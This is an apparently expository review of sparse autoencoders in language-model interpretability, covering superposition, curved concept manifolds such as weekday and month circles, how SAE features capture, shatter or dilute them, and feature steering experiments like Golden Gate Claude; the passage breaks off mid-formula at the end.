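# Sparse Autoencoder Features as Low-Dimensional Manifolds in Language Models, and Their Use in Steering Output

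## Background: activations, sparse autoencoders, manifolds and steering

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network that rewrites the internal state of a language model as a sum of a few directions, chosen from a learned set of many thousands or millions. It is one of the main tools of mechanistic interpretability, the study of what happens inside a neural network when it produces an output. Researchers use SAEs to find out what a model represents as it processes a text, and to change what the model writes by adding or removing particular directions while it runs. Both uses assume that a concept corresponds to a single direction. Many concepts do not seem to fit this assumption. Weekdays, years and temperatures, for instance, appear to lie along curves or curved surfaces, and a single direction covers only part of such a shape.

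### Activations and the residual stream

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a long list of numbers. Almost all current models are transformers, which revise these lists through a stack of layers and predict the next token from the final version. An activation is the list at one layer and one token position. It corresponds to a point, or an arrow from the origin, in a space with one dimension for each number in the list, usually a few thousand.

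Each layer reads the list and adds its own output to it. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, writes the state after any layer as the token's starting vector plus the outputs of all the layers so far. This running total is called the residual stream. A researcher can add a vector to it halfway through the model, much as a layer does, and all the later layers then work with the result. The residual stream has no preferred coordinates. No operation singles out its 1,217th number, for example, so there is little reason to expect that number to mean anything alone. If meaning is represented in a simple way at all, it is more likely to be as a direction that involves many coordinates.

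### Why researchers expected one direction per concept

The linear representation hypothesis is that a model represents a concept as one direction, and that the length of the activation along that direction gives the concept's strength. If so, projecting an activation onto the direction should measure how strongly the concept is present, and adding the direction to an activation should make the model behave as if the concept were stronger. Barez and colleagues distinguish a strong version, in which all concepts work this way, from a weak one, in which only some do. They regard the evidence for the weak version as good and list many counterexamples to the strong one.

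A second hypothesis, superposition, is that models represent more concepts than they have dimensions by using directions that are almost, but not exactly, perpendicular. A space of 4,000 dimensions holds only 4,000 mutually perpendicular directions, and a language model presumably needs many more concepts than that. *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) demonstrated the effect in very small networks, but warned that it was unclear how much would carry over to real ones. Because each direction overlaps slightly with many others, concepts can interfere with one another. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, explains that if concepts are rare, few of them are present at once, so the overlaps seldom do much harm. Common or important concepts tend to get directions with less overlap than rare ones do. Superposition is still a hypothesis for large language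 models. The usual evidence for it is that single neurons respond to several unrelated things, but, as Barez and colleagues point out, such neurons can arise in other ways.

Together, the two hypotheses describe an activation as the sum of a few directions from a very large set. Recovering such a set from examples is called sparse dictionary learning, and researchers studied it in neuroscience and signal processing long before anyone applied it to language models. If the description is right, a good enough dictionary should contain one entry for each concept.

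### How a sparse autoencoder works

An SAE takes one activation at a time, always from the same place in the model. Call the activation h. The first half of the network, the encoder, multiplies h by a matrix of learned weights, adds a learned offset, and sets every negative result to zero:

z = ReLU(W h + b)

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, so the result z is a list of non-negative numbers, one for each unit of the SAE. These units are the SAE's features, and their number is the dictionary width. After training, nearly all entries of z are exactly zero for any given token. The literature also uses the word "feature" for the concept that a unit may stand for, although the unit and the concept may not match.

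The second half, the decoder, rebuilds the activation from this list. Each feature i has a fixed vector dᵢ, its decoder direction, and the decoder adds these up in proportion to the entries of z, together with a constant offset c:

ĥ = c + z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + z₃d₃ + …

Training adjusts the weights of both halves over a large number of activations in order to make the following loss small:

loss = ‖h − ĥ‖² + λ (z₁ + z₂ + z₃ + …)

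The left-hand term is the reconstruction error, the squared distance between the activation and its copy. The right-hand term is a sparsity penalty, which discourages having many features active. Raising λ, the weight on the penalty, leaves fewer features active but makes the copy worse. The SAE could lower the penalty without making anything sparser by shrinking all the entries of z and lengthening the decoder directions to compensate. To prevent this, designers usually fix the length of each decoder direction at one or build the length into the penalty.

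In *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2024), Templeton, Conerly and colleagues at Anthropic trained SAEs of this kind on the residual stream of Claude 3 Sonnet, then the company's medium-sized model. The widest SAE had about 34 million features, of which, on average, fewer than 300 were active on a token. About 65% of the features were never active in a sample of ten million tokens. The reconstructions accounted for at least 65% of the variance in the activations, but it is hard to judge from that percentage how much the remaining variance, up to 35%, matters. In *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024), Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues give a more informative measure. When they replaced GPT-4's activations at one layer with the reconstructions of a 16-million-feature SAE, the model predicted text about as well as one trained with a tenth of the computing power.

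The studies of curved structure use several SAE variants, which differ mainly in how they decide which features may be active. The ReLU version just described penalises the size of the entries as well as their number, so it tends to underestimate how strongly a feature is present. TopK, which Gao and colleagues introduced for language models, drops the penalty and keeps only the k largest entries for each activation. BatchTopK (Bussmann, Leask and Nanda, 2024, *BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders*) applies the limit to a whole batch, so k becomes the average number of features per activation and a complicated token can use more features than a simple one. JumpReLU (Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues, 2024, *Jumping Ahead*) gives each feature its own learned threshold, sets everything below it to zero, and penalises only the number of active features.

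*Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues, 2025) changes the training target to keep general features from disappearing. It trains a series of nested dictionaries, each of which must reconstruct the activation without using the larger ones. In a wide ordinary SAE, a feature for punctuation marks tends to split into separate features for commas, periods and question marks, because activating one specific feature incurs a smaller sparsity penalty than activating a general and a specific one together. This splitting complicates the hope of finding one feature per concept, since what counts as one concept then depends partly on the dictionary width. The learned features also depend on the random starting point. Barez and colleagues report that two SAEs trained on the same data often share fewer than half of their features.

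### Manifolds

A direction suits a concept that comes in degrees. Weekdays do not come in degrees: they come in an order that returns to its beginning. Suppose that a model places its activations for the seven days evenly around a circle, with Monday at angle 0 and each later day about 51 degrees further on. Several groups have reported roughly this arrangement. Measured from the centre of the circle, and with u and v standing for two perpendicular directions of length one, the position of a day at angle θ is

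r cos θ · u + r sin θ · v

where r is the radius. A circle of this kind is a simple example of a manifold, which in this literature means a curved, low-dimensional surface on or near which the activations for one concept lie.

A manifold's intrinsic dimension is the number of coordinates needed to locate a point on it. A circle has intrinsic dimension one, because the angle is enough. The ambient dimension is the number of dimensions of the smallest flat space that contains the manifold. For a circle this is two, because it fits in a plane but not on a line. (A coiled spring also has intrinsic dimension one, but its ambient dimension is three.) Under the linear representation hypothesis, one direction is enough for each concept, but one direction is not enough to represent the days of the week on a circle. If u is the direction from the centre to Monday, Monday's projection onto u is the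 radius r. Tuesday and Sunday both project to about 0.62r, so the projection shows how close a day is to Monday but not which side of Monday it is on.

Moving an activation from one day to another along a straight line causes a related difficulty. The midpoint of the line from Monday to Thursday lies only 0.22r from the centre, where no day is represented. An activation there is off-manifold, meaning that it is unlike those the model produces without intervention, and the later layers were not trained to handle it.

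The mathematical definition of a manifold is stricter. Every small patch must look like flat space of one fixed dimension, with no gaps, corners or self-crossings. Seven noisy clusters of weekday activations cannot show this, because they would fit a heptagon as well as a circle. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (Bhalla, Fel and colleagues, 2026) calls the word "partly convention" and "partly hope", and leaves open whether real activations satisfy the definition.

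An SAE can still represent a circle, but it needs more than one feature. It may use a small fixed group of features for the whole circle (capture), separate features for separate pieces (shattering), or many overlapping and partly redundant features (dilution). *Can SAEs Capture Neural Geometry?*, an essay by the interpretability company Goodfire, recalls that it was natural to hope for one feature per concept. How features correspond to concepts instead depends on which of these arrangements an SAE learns.

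### Steering, with an example in three dimensions

Steering means changing activations while the model runs in order to change its output. The simplest operation adds a multiple of a direction d to the activation:

h′ = h + αd

The number α is the steering coefficient. A positive α adds the direction and a negative α subtracts it. The direction may be the decoder direction of an SAE feature, but Goodfire's *The World Inside Neural Networks* describes the more common method, in which researchers average the activations for two contrasting sets of texts, such as true and false statements, and subtract one average from the other.

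The other standard operation, clamping, requires an SAE and sets a feature's activation to a chosen value whatever the text. *Steering LLMs?* (Jørgensen and Hansen, 2026) describes the steps. The SAE first encodes h as z and decodes z to ĥ, which leaves a reconstruction error e = h − ĥ. The feature's entry in z is then replaced with the chosen value, and the decoder runs again on the edited z. Finally, e is added to the decoder's output so that the reconstruction error does not disturb the model.

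A toy model with three-number activations shows how the operations compare. Let the activation be h = (2, 1, 0.5). The SAE has a feature A with decoder direction a = (1, 0, 0) and a feature B with decoder direction b = (0.6, 0.8, 0), both of length one. Suppose A and B each have an activation value of 1, all other features are inactive, and the decoder's offset is zero. The reconstruction is a + b = (1.6, 0.8, 0), and the error is (0.4, 0.2, 0.5).

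Clamping A to 6 makes the decoder output 6a + b = (6.6, 0.8, 0), and adding the error back gives the activation (7, 1, 0.5). Adding 5a to h gives the same result, because clamping a feature to a value s always adds its decoder direction multiplied by s minus the feature's current value. Over a whole text, however, the two operations differ. Adding 5a shifts the activation at every token by the same amount, while clamping A to 6 shifts it by 6a where A was inactive and by −2a where A was already at 8.

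Steering along a also changes the readout for feature B. The readout of an activation along a direction is its projection onto that direction, computed by multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding the products. Along b, the readout is 0.6 × 2 + 0.8 × 1 = 2 before steering and 0.6 × 7 + 0.8 × 1 = 5 afterwards. It rises by 3, although the steering added only a multiple of a, because a and b are not perpendicular. Cosine similarity is 1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for perpendicular ones and −1 for opposite ones. For vectors of length one, it equals the projection of one onto the other, which is 0.6 for a and b. Adding αa changes the readout along b by α times this cosine, here 5 × 0.6 = 3. In a real SAE, the change in B's activation value would only roughly follow this rule, because the encoder has its own weights, which need not match the decoder directions.

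Superposition makes it hard to steer one feature without affecting others. Thousands of feature directions are only almost perpendicular, so a large push along one shifts the readouts of many others. With a steering coefficient of 300, a cosine similarity of 0.02 between two directions shifts the second readout by 6. The largest overlaps tend to be between features with related meanings, as Templeton and colleagues found when they used cosine similarity to identify the neighbours of individual features.

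### Golden Gate Claude

Templeton and colleagues found an SAE feature that responded to the Golden Gate Bridge. Its strongest activations were almost all on references to the bridge, in several languages and even in images, although the SAE was trained only on text. It also activated more weakly on some other landmarks. When they clamped the feature to ten times the highest value they had observed, the model began to describe itself as the bridge. In May 2024, Anthropic made a version of the model with this feature amplified available online for 24 hours. Anthropic's announcement, *Golden Gate Claude*, reports that the model recommended spending ten dollars on driving across the bridge and paying the toll, and that it responded to a request for a love story with one about a car that longed to cross the bridge. The demonstration made feature steering widely known.

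Another feature responded to errors in code. With this feature set to three times its maximum, the model invented an error message for a correct program. At minus five times the maximum, it gave the output a faulty program would have produced without the bug. These results are impressive, but the interventions were extreme. No text brings a feature to ten times its maximum, and the encoder never produces a negative value, so the resulting activations were very likely off-manifold. The examples were also hand-picked. Anthropic's *Evaluating feature steering* (October 2024) calls the experiments qualitative and their results promising. The experiments did not measure controllability (how reliably an intervention produces the intended change) or side effects such as lost fluency, lost ability or shifts in unrelated features.

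Research on curved structure since then has had to address three questions, and answering yes to one does not settle the others. The first is whether the structure exists in the activations or is an artifact of noise or the choice of examples. The second is whether SAE features represent the structure, if it exists, in a usable form. A good reconstruction must preserve a circle, as Bhalla and colleagues note, but may scatter it over dozens of features with unrelated labels. The third is whether knowing a manifold's shape makes steering more reliable, or reduces its side effects, compared with pushing along a straight line.

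## Theory and synthetic data: how a sparse dictionary can represent a curve

### Why a model might form curves

One explanation of curved representations is that a model gives similar vectors to similar values of a concept. The vector for 1 March would then lie near the vector for 2 March and far from the one for 1 September, and together the vectors should trace out the shape of the concept. Modell, Rubin-Delanchy and Whiteley (2025) turned this idea into a theorem in *The Origins of Representation Manifolds in Large Language Models*. They treat a concept as a metric space, a set of values with a distance between every two of them. For dates, the distance could be the number of days between them, counted the short way round the year. They assume that each value corresponds to one direction in activation space, and that the direction changes continuously with the value. They also assume that,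 for nearby values, the cosine similarity of the two directions depends smoothly on the squared distance between the values and falls as that distance grows.

The squared straight-line distance between two unit vectors is 2 minus twice their cosine similarity. If two values of the concept are a small distance s apart, their vectors have a cosine similarity of about 1 − cs² for some constant c, so the vectors are about √(2c) · s apart. Adding up many such steps shows that any path along the manifold is √(2c) times as long as the matching path through the concept. The manifold therefore preserves distances within the concept, up to this constant factor, when measured along the curve rather than straight across it.

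The theorem does not determine how the curve sits in space. Modell and colleagues suggest that it may bend through more dimensions than it needs because much of what a later layer does to an activation is linear. If a number z is represented along a gentle arc, a linear map can read off z but not z². Adding a coordinate that varies as z² makes both readable, and further coordinates can do the same for higher powers.

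Modell and colleagues tested the predictions on GPT-2 small and on a text-embedding model from OpenAI, which turns a whole passage into one vector. For dates of the year in the embedding model, distance along the manifold and distance in the calendar correlated at 0.97, although the fit depended on keeping only the first few principal components (the directions in which the vectors vary most). For the years 1900 to 1999 in GPT-2, the order was almost perfect, with a rank correlation above 0.99, but recent years lay further apart than early ones. The fit became close when they measured the time before 2019, the year of GPT-2's release, on a logarithmic scale. That scale is plausible for a model trained on recent text, but they adopted it only after an ordinary scale had failed to fit.

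This account takes for granted that cosine similarity tracks the distance between values. Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, derive the geometry from the statistics of text instead. They begin with word embeddings, an older kind of language model that gives each word one fixed vector and learns only from how often pairs of words occur near each other. Let Pᵢⱼ be the probability of finding words i and j together, and Pᵢ and Pⱼ their separate probabilities. The relevant quantity is

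Mᵢⱼ = (Pᵢⱼ − PᵢPⱼ) / ½(Pᵢⱼ + PᵢPⱼ)

which is positive when two words occur together more often than chance would predict. Karkada had shown earlier, with other colleagues, that the principal components of trained embeddings are the leading eigenvectors of this table.

Now suppose that how often two months occur together depends only on the interval between them. January and February then have the same entry as November and December, and each row of the months' table is the row above it shifted by one place. The eigenvectors of any such table are sines and cosines. Up to a common factor, month number m gets the coordinates

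√λ₁ cos(2πm/12), √λ₁ sin(2πm/12), √λ₂ cos(4πm/12), √λ₂ sin(4πm/12), …

where the λs are the table's eigenvalues. The first two coordinates trace a circle. The next two go round twice a year, and look like ripples on the circle in a three-dimensional plot. On Wikipedia, co-occurrence falls off roughly exponentially as the interval grows, and in that case the faster waves have smaller amplitudes. This is why a plot of the top two principal components shows a clean circle. Historical years have a first and a last member, so the same argument gives them an open curve with ripples.

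Each further wave in the ripples adds to the number of dimensions the curve spans. Twelve points can span up to eleven dimensions around their centre, so an SAE may need many more features to represent the "circle" of months accurately than it would for a flat circle.

Karkada and colleagues deleted all the co-occurrences between months from the Wikipedia statistics, and 1,000-dimensional embeddings still placed the months in a circle in the right order. They attribute this to the many other words that are seasonal too. "Ski" occurs more often with December than with August, and "beach" the other way round, so the time of year affects a large part of the co-occurrence table. Deleting the 144 entries for pairs of months hardly changes the table's leading eigenvectors. The circle still appeared when they kept only the months and a handful of strongly seasonal words, but not when they replaced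 the seasonal words with number words.

The proofs cover only word embeddings. Karkada and colleagues found the same shapes in large language models, but those models also use context. For example, when a prompt makes clear that "May" is a month, the circle becomes rounder from layer to layer, which the theory does not explain. The theory also applies only where the symmetry exists. Storan, Tolias and Miolane (2026), in *Group-Invariant Statistics Determine Embedding Geometry*, extend it to other symmetries, including musical chords (which give the circle of fifths) and positions in the night sky (which give a sphere with higher-order ripples). For months, they replaced every entry in the table with the average for its interval, and these averages accounted for 87% of the variation in a Wikipedia sample of 17 million tokens. For stars and constellations, the same sample showed no relation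 between co-occurrence and position, and only four of 24 astronomy books showed a significant one. Storan and colleagues accept that many families of words have no such symmetry.

Whether cyclic statistics produce a circle depends partly on compression. In *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026) trained small ReLU autoencoders on twelve inputs with cyclic correlations. With fewer than six hidden dimensions, the network arranged the inputs in a circle. The overlap between neighbours was useful because an active input helped to reconstruct others that tended to occur with it. With six to ten dimensions, the network used pairs of opposite directions instead, and with twelve it gave each input its own perpendicular direction. On real text, an autoencoder that compressed 10,000 words into 1,000 dimensions placed the months in a circle. Weight decay,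 a common training penalty on large weights, also favours circular arrangements.

### A circle worked by hand

Suppose a model represents a concept on a circle of radius one, centred on the origin, and for simplicity let the SAE's decoder offset be zero. The SAE must reconstruct the circle from decoder directions of length one and non-negative activation values. The quality of the reconstruction then depends on how many features may be active at once.

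With one active feature, the best reconstruction of a point on the unit circle is its projection onto that feature's direction. If the angle between them is φ, the error is sin φ. With n directions spaced evenly round the circle, every point is within an angle of π/n of the nearest one, so the worst error is sin(π/n). This is 0.87 for three directions, 0.43 for seven and 0.13 for 24. Once n is large, halving the error takes about twice as many features. Seven directions would reconstruct the seven weekdays exactly if each pointed at a different day. The error of 0.43 occurs halfway between days, so it wouldn't affect weekdays, but it would matter for hue or time of day, which can take values in between.

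If two features can be active at once, three directions are enough to represent the whole circle exactly. With directions at 0, 120 and 240 degrees, the point at 40 degrees is about 1.14 times the first plus 0.74 times the second. Every other point can be written the same way, using the two directions it lies between. Two directions can span a plane, but they would not be enough here because feature activations cannot be negative, so two directions reach only the points between them.

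Three features can rebuild the circle perfectly, but adding more still lowers a ReLU SAE's loss because the sparsity penalty depends on the sum of the activation values. At the midpoint between two neighbouring directions, this sum is 1/cos(π/n) for n directions, which is 2 for three directions, 1.41 for four and 1.11 for seven. Each extra direction brings the sum closer to its lower bound of 1.

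### Capture and the recovery theorem

Real activations contain many concepts at once. Bhalla and colleagues describe an activation as an additive mixture of manifolds, that is, as a sum of points with one point from each manifold whose concept is present:

h = m₁ + m₂ + m₃ + …

Only a few of the many possible manifolds contribute to any one activation. Each manifold lies in a flat subspace of dimension k, called its ambient dimension. If every manifold is a ray from the origin, the description reduces to the linear representation hypothesis. Bhalla and colleagues offer this description as a case where exact statements are possible, and do not claim that networks work this way.

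Under their definition, an SAE captures a manifold at precision ε if a fixed group of at most k features reconstructs every point on the manifold with an error of at most ε. The activations of these features then change smoothly along the manifold and serve as coordinates, although Goodfire points out that straight axes are not the most natural coordinates for a curved surface.

The recovery theorem gives conditions under which capture is certain:

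- The dictionary contains k features whose decoder directions span exactly the manifold's subspace. For a circle, this means two directions that lie in the circle's plane and not along the same line.
- The mutual coherence μ of the dictionary, which is the largest absolute cosine similarity between any two decoder directions, is below 1/(2k−1). The limit is 1/3 for a circle and 1/5 for a manifold that needs three dimensions. If directions overlap more than this, features outside the group can stand in for features inside it.
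- The SAE rebuilds the points of the manifold with an error of at most λ, for some small λ.

If all three conditions hold, the group alone rebuilds the manifold with an error proportional to λ. The proof compares the SAE's code with the one exact code that uses only the group. Both give almost the same vector, and low coherence then forces the activations outside the group to be small. The bound on those activations contains the factor 1/(1 − (2k−1)μ). For a circle, this factor is 1.4 when μ is 0.1 but 10 when μ is 0.3, so the guarantee weakens well before the coherence reaches its limit.

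These conditions are strict, and they are sufficient but not necessary. The three directions that rebuilt the circle perfectly have an absolute cosine similarity of 0.5 with one another, above the limit of 1/3. The theorem also covers only points from a single manifold. For a sum of points from several manifolds, the classical results behind the theorem would require k to be the total number of features for all the concepts present. With four circles at once, the limit on μ falls to 1/15.

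A further difficulty is that the theorem assumes the code is computed by an idealised procedure, orthogonal matching pursuit, which an SAE does not use. This procedure picks the direction that best matches the activation, then repeatedly picks the best match for whatever is still unexplained, refitting all the coefficients, which may be negative, at each step. An SAE's encoder has only one step, with a single weighted sum for each feature. Bhalla and colleagues deliberately separate the dictionary from the encoder, so their theorem concerns only the quality of the dictionary.

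In the circle's exact code with two active features, each feature's value follows one sine curve on one side of its direction and a different one on the other, with a corner where they meet. A single weighted sum cannot produce that corner, so an SAE cannot learn this code. It can still rebuild the circle exactly from the same three directions by giving each feature the value ⅔(1 + cos φ), where φ is the angle between the point and the feature's direction. (The constant parts cancel because the three directions add up to zero.) But then all three features are active almost everywhere, instead of only two.

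### Shattering and dilution

When the dictionary has spare features, training may spread them along a manifold instead of reusing a small group. Bhalla and colleagues call this tiling, a term from neuroscience that describes how many cells each respond to one small region of physical space. Tiling has two forms.

In shattering, different stretches of the manifold share almost no active features. The circle code with seven directions and one active feature is a pure case. The number of features depends on the size of the manifold and how finely the features tile it, and depends little on the ambient dimension.

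In dilution, several features are active at each point on the manifold, and the active set changes gradually from one point to the next. For example, a circle might be represented by 20 directions, with five or six active at any point. No group of k features is enough to reconstruct the manifold, and the total number of features is often about ten times k.

A single feature is a coordinate under capture, a landmark under shattering, and one of several partial, overlapping descriptions of a region under dilution. Bhalla and colleagues consider dilution the hardest of the three to interpret.

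Bhalla and colleagues prove that a dictionary of landmark points, which rebuilds each activation as a weighted average of a few landmarks, does not separate concepts that add together. Suppose an activation is the sum of a weekday part and a colour part, which lie in perpendicular subspaces. A landmark near such activations represents a combination, such as Monday with red. Every such landmark lies away from the weekday manifold by about the length of the colour part, so no selection of them describes the weekdays alone. An ordinary SAE avoids this problem because its decoder adds features without requiring their weights to sum to one.

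### Experiments with known shapes

To find out which arrangement training produces, Bhalla and colleagues made synthetic data from eight types of shape: circles, spheres, tori, Möbius strips, Swiss rolls, helices, flat disks and line segments. Six variants of each gave 48 manifolds. They scaled the manifolds to the same average size and placed them at random orientations in a 128-dimensional space. Each sample was the sum of four points, one from each of four randomly chosen manifolds, plus negligible noise. They trained TopK SAEs with 512 features on two million samples, and varied the number of active features from 3 to 25.

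Bhalla and colleagues' score closely follows the definition of capture. For each manifold, they selected the decoder directions that best explained its known contribution, roughly as many directions as the manifold has ambient dimensions. They then switched off all other features and measured how much of the contribution the SAE still reconstructed. The score peaked at about four active features. With fewer, single features served several unrelated manifolds, which they class as shattering, although it fits their definition only loosely. With more, redundant features were active at every point and the SAE moved into dilution.

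The peak is the best of the settings tried, but the SAE probably does not fully capture the shapes there. The eight shapes have an average ambient dimension of about 2.6, so capturing four of them at once should take around ten active features, and an SAE limited to four has only one per shape. A statistical method that groups features by their joint activity separated the manifolds most cleanly at about 8 to 16 active features, a range that includes this estimate. The recovery theorem cannot settle whether capture is complete, because for ten active features it requires pairwise absolute cosine similarities below 0.053, and 512 directions in 128 dimensions cannot all have similarities below about 0.077.

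The data were also less crowded than a language model's activations presumably are. Bhalla and colleagues count manifolds as being in superposition when their ambient dimensions add up to more than the dimension of the whole space. Here they add up to roughly 126, just under the 128 available.

Jerpelea and Ananthram (2026), in *A Deeper Analysis of Block-Sparse Featurizers*, ran an independent test with 128 concepts in 128 dimensions. Half of the concepts were line segments and half were curved, and each sample again combined four. The single SAE feature whose activity most closely followed a concept explained, on average, 36% of the variance in that concept's contribution. Grouping features after training by which ones were active together raised this to 60% with one method and 65% with another.

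When some concepts were then made to tend to occur together, as concepts in text do, the single features did no worse, but the two grouping methods fell to 41% and 59%. A method that looks for features with related activity can easily merge two concepts that often share a context. Good results on independent concepts may therefore overstate how well grouping would work on a language model.

### How a growing dictionary divides its features

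Both the width of the dictionary and the number of active features matter. Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025), in *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, trained ReLU SAEs on points from a circle. With 4 features, each responded to a wide arc. With 8 and then 24, the arcs narrowed, and the loss kept falling slowly until dozens of features covered the circle. This agrees with the calculation above, in which extra directions reduced the sparsity penalty even after the reconstruction was exact.

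The worry is that a feature used to tile a common circle is not available for a rare concept. To study the trade-off, Michaud and colleagues adapted a model that Ari Brill had developed for the way neural networks improve with size. They assume that each feature serves only one concept and that different concepts occupy perpendicular subspaces. The total loss is then a sum over concepts:

total loss = p₁L(n₁) + p₂L(n₂) + p₃L(n₃) + …

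Here pᵢ is the frequency of concept i, nᵢ is the number of features assigned to it, and L(n) is the loss that remains with n features. If every concept is a plain direction, one feature per concept is enough, and the best SAE with N features covers the N most common concepts. For a manifold, however, L may keep falling as n grows. Michaud and colleagues assume a power law for both quantities:

pᵢ ∝ 1/i^(1+α) and L(n) ∝ 1/n^β

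A large α means frequency drops steeply from common concepts to rare ones. A small β means each extra tile helps only a little, but the returns diminish slowly.

At the best allocation, one more feature lowers the total loss by the same amount wherever it goes. The gain from giving it to concept i is proportional to pᵢ/nᵢ^(1+β). Setting the gains equal for all concepts gives

nᵢ ∝ 1/i^γ, where γ = (1+α)/(1+β)

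If β is larger than α, γ is below one and the sum 1 + 1/2^γ + 1/3^γ + … grows without limit. The most common concepts then take a shrinking share of the features as the dictionary widens, and the number of concepts found rises in proportion to N. If β is smaller than α, γ is above one and the sum has a limit. The most common concepts then keep a fixed share of the features however wide the dictionary becomes, and the number of concepts found rises only as N^((1+β)/(1+α)). With α at 0.5 and β at 0.05, making the dictionary ten times as wide yields only about five times as many concepts.

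A single manifold can be enough to make an SAE find far fewer concepts than it has features. Michaud and colleagues simulated a case in which the most frequent concept was a manifold and all the others were plain directions. With β much smaller than α, an SAE with 100 million features found only three million concepts.

They do not claim to know whether β is smaller than α in real SAEs. On hollow spheres in six to eight dimensions, they measured a β of about 0.05, which is low enough for tiling to dominate under any of their estimates of α. But all points on a hollow sphere are equally far from the origin, and when they let that distance vary between 0.5 and 2, the loss stopped improving at about two features per dimension, one for each direction along each axis. They consider this case more realistic because the strength of a concept varies in real activations, and call it probably the strongest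 argument against runaway tiling.

The early plateau may result from how the encoder's thresholds work. Suppose that a feature activates only on points within 18 degrees of its direction when they are at distance 1 from the origin. With the same threshold, it activates on points within about 62 degrees at distance 2, and on none at distance 0.9. Narrow tiles are therefore hard to maintain when the strength varies. The solution with two features per axis is close to capture, but the recovery theorem does not cover it because its opposite directions have an absolute cosine similarity of 1.

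There is little evidence on α. In two SAEs from Gemma Scope, a public collection for Google's Gemma 2 models, Michaud and colleagues ranked the features by how often they were active. Frequency fell with rank as a power law with exponents of 0.74 and 0.57, so they suggest that α is about 0.5 to 0.7. In their formula, however, this exponent is 1 + α, which would make α negative and rule out the tiling regime. Both readings are uncertain because tiling would itself change how often features are active. Michaud and colleagues also estimate α at between 0.07 and 0.34 from the rate at which language models improve with size, but they call this estimate highly speculative.

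They also checked more directly whether many features tile one low-dimensional manifold, which would crowd their decoder directions together. In SAEs for a Gemma 2 model with two billion parameters, they did not find that a large share of features had near-duplicates. In the one dictionary they examined closely, each near-duplicate pair included a feature that was never active. This is evidence against thousands of narrow features tiling one manifold, but weaker evidence against dilution, in which a few dozen broad features can overlap without being near-duplicates.

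### From toy data to language models

Experiments on synthetic data can show that an arrangement is possible and that training finds it when activations have a given form, but not that a language model's activations have that form. The shapes in these experiments are smooth and evenly sampled, and the researchers know which ones each activation contains. In a language model, some values of a concept are far more common than others, concepts occur together, and context may change the shape of a manifold. Michaud and colleagues also do not know how an SAE would divide its features on a rippled curve, which has one intrinsic dimension but winds through many others.

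The numerical results of the toy experiments transfer to language models even less well than the mechanisms do. Bhalla and colleagues found dilution in SAEs trained on Llama 3.1 8B, consistent with their toy results, but the optimum of four active features comes from a toy setup with four manifolds per sample. Nobody knows how many concepts a language model's activation contains or how many dimensions each occupies, so the toy experiments do not show how many active features an SAE for a real model should have.

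## Measurements of the decoder directions themselves

An SAE's decoder directions stay fixed after training, so researchers can study their arrangement without running the language model. If many features tile one curve in a real model, their directions should show some sign of it. Michaud and colleagues ran a simple test by searching for near-duplicate directions, and found little crowding. Other studies have looked for less extreme kinds of order.

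### Order at three scales

Li, Michaud and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Concepts*, made an early survey of the SAE features of Gemma 2 2B, starting with groups of four features. In older word embeddings, the step from "man" to "woman" is roughly the same vector as the step from "king" to "queen", so the four words form a parallelogram. If the two steps share a direction but not a length, the shape is a trapezoid. Li and colleagues clustered the differences between pairs of decoder directions, expecting each cluster to correspond to one relation, such as country to capital, but found mostly noise.

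To find out why parallelograms among the decoder directions were poor, Li and colleagues examined the model's activations at an early layer, where many SAE features correspond to single tokens, using pairs of words with known relations. The parallelograms were poor there too. The differences between paired words varied most along a direction that tracked word length, so a long name like "Switzerland" distorted the parallelogram it formed with "Bern", "Austria" and "Vienna". Li and colleagues removed such distractor directions with linear discriminant analysis, which keeps the directions that best separate known groups relative to the variation within each group. The differences then formed much tighter clusters. But the method uses the known relations to choose which directions to keep, so one would expect some tightening in any case. The improvement was also in activations, not decoder directions,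 so parallelograms among SAE features remain a conjecture.

The evidence is better for large groups. For an SAE with about 16,000 features at layer 12, Li and colleagues recorded which features were active in the same block of 256 tokens, across 50,000 documents. Of the five measures of joint activity they tried, the phi coefficient worked best:

φ = (n₁₁n₀₀ − n₁₀n₀₁) / √(a₁a₀b₁b₀)

Here n₁₁ is the number of blocks in which both features are active, n₀₀ is the number in which neither is, and n₁₀ and n₀₁ are the numbers in which only one is. The first feature is active in a₁ blocks and inactive in a₀, and b₁ and b₀ are the same counts for the second. The formula gives the ordinary correlation between two yes-or-no variables.

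Clustering the features by these scores, without using their directions, gave one group for code and mathematics and another for English text. With three groups, the English features split into one set for dialogue and short messages and another for scientific papers. Li and colleagues then tested whether features in the same group also point in similar directions. They compared the groups with a second clustering based on cosine similarity, and they trained a classifier to predict a feature's group from its direction. The results exceeded the random baselines by 954 and 74 standard deviations, respectively. These figures rule out chance but don't measure how strong the relationship is. The groups are also very coarse. Two features can share a block while being active 200 tokens apart, so the scores mostly reflect a document's topic rather than finer structure such as the order of the weekdays.

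At the largest scale, Li and colleagues compared the whole cloud of directions with a round Gaussian cloud. The variance along the principal components fell as a power of their rank, with an exponent of −0.47 at layer 12 and about −0.25 at layers 0 and 24. By the hundredth component, the variance had therefore fallen to about a ninth of its initial value at layer 12, but only to about a third at layers 0 and 24. The variance of the model's activations declined much more slowly. Li and colleagues suggest that middle layers may compress information into fewer dimensions, but they do not settle the cause.

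Their measure of clumping, "clustering entropy", is harder to interpret. It is the amount by which the cloud's entropy falls below that of a Gaussian with the same covariance, so a larger value should mean more clumping. But they report smaller values in the middle layers and describe those layers as the most clustered.

### Counting dimensions by counting neighbours

Principal component analysis measures how many linear dimensions a set of points spans, which can be eleven for the rippled circle of months. The Levina–Bickel estimator instead estimates the intrinsic dimension, which is one for that circle, from how quickly the number of neighbours grows with distance. Doubling the radius around a point multiplies the number of neighbours by 2 on a curve, by 4 on a surface, and by 2ᵈ on a manifold of intrinsic dimension d.

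Let rⱼ be the distance from a point to its j-th nearest neighbour, and consider the k nearest. If the points are evenly spread nearby, the share of these neighbours within a fraction t of the distance rₖ is about tᵈ. The average of log(rₖ/rⱼ) is then 1/d, so the estimate is

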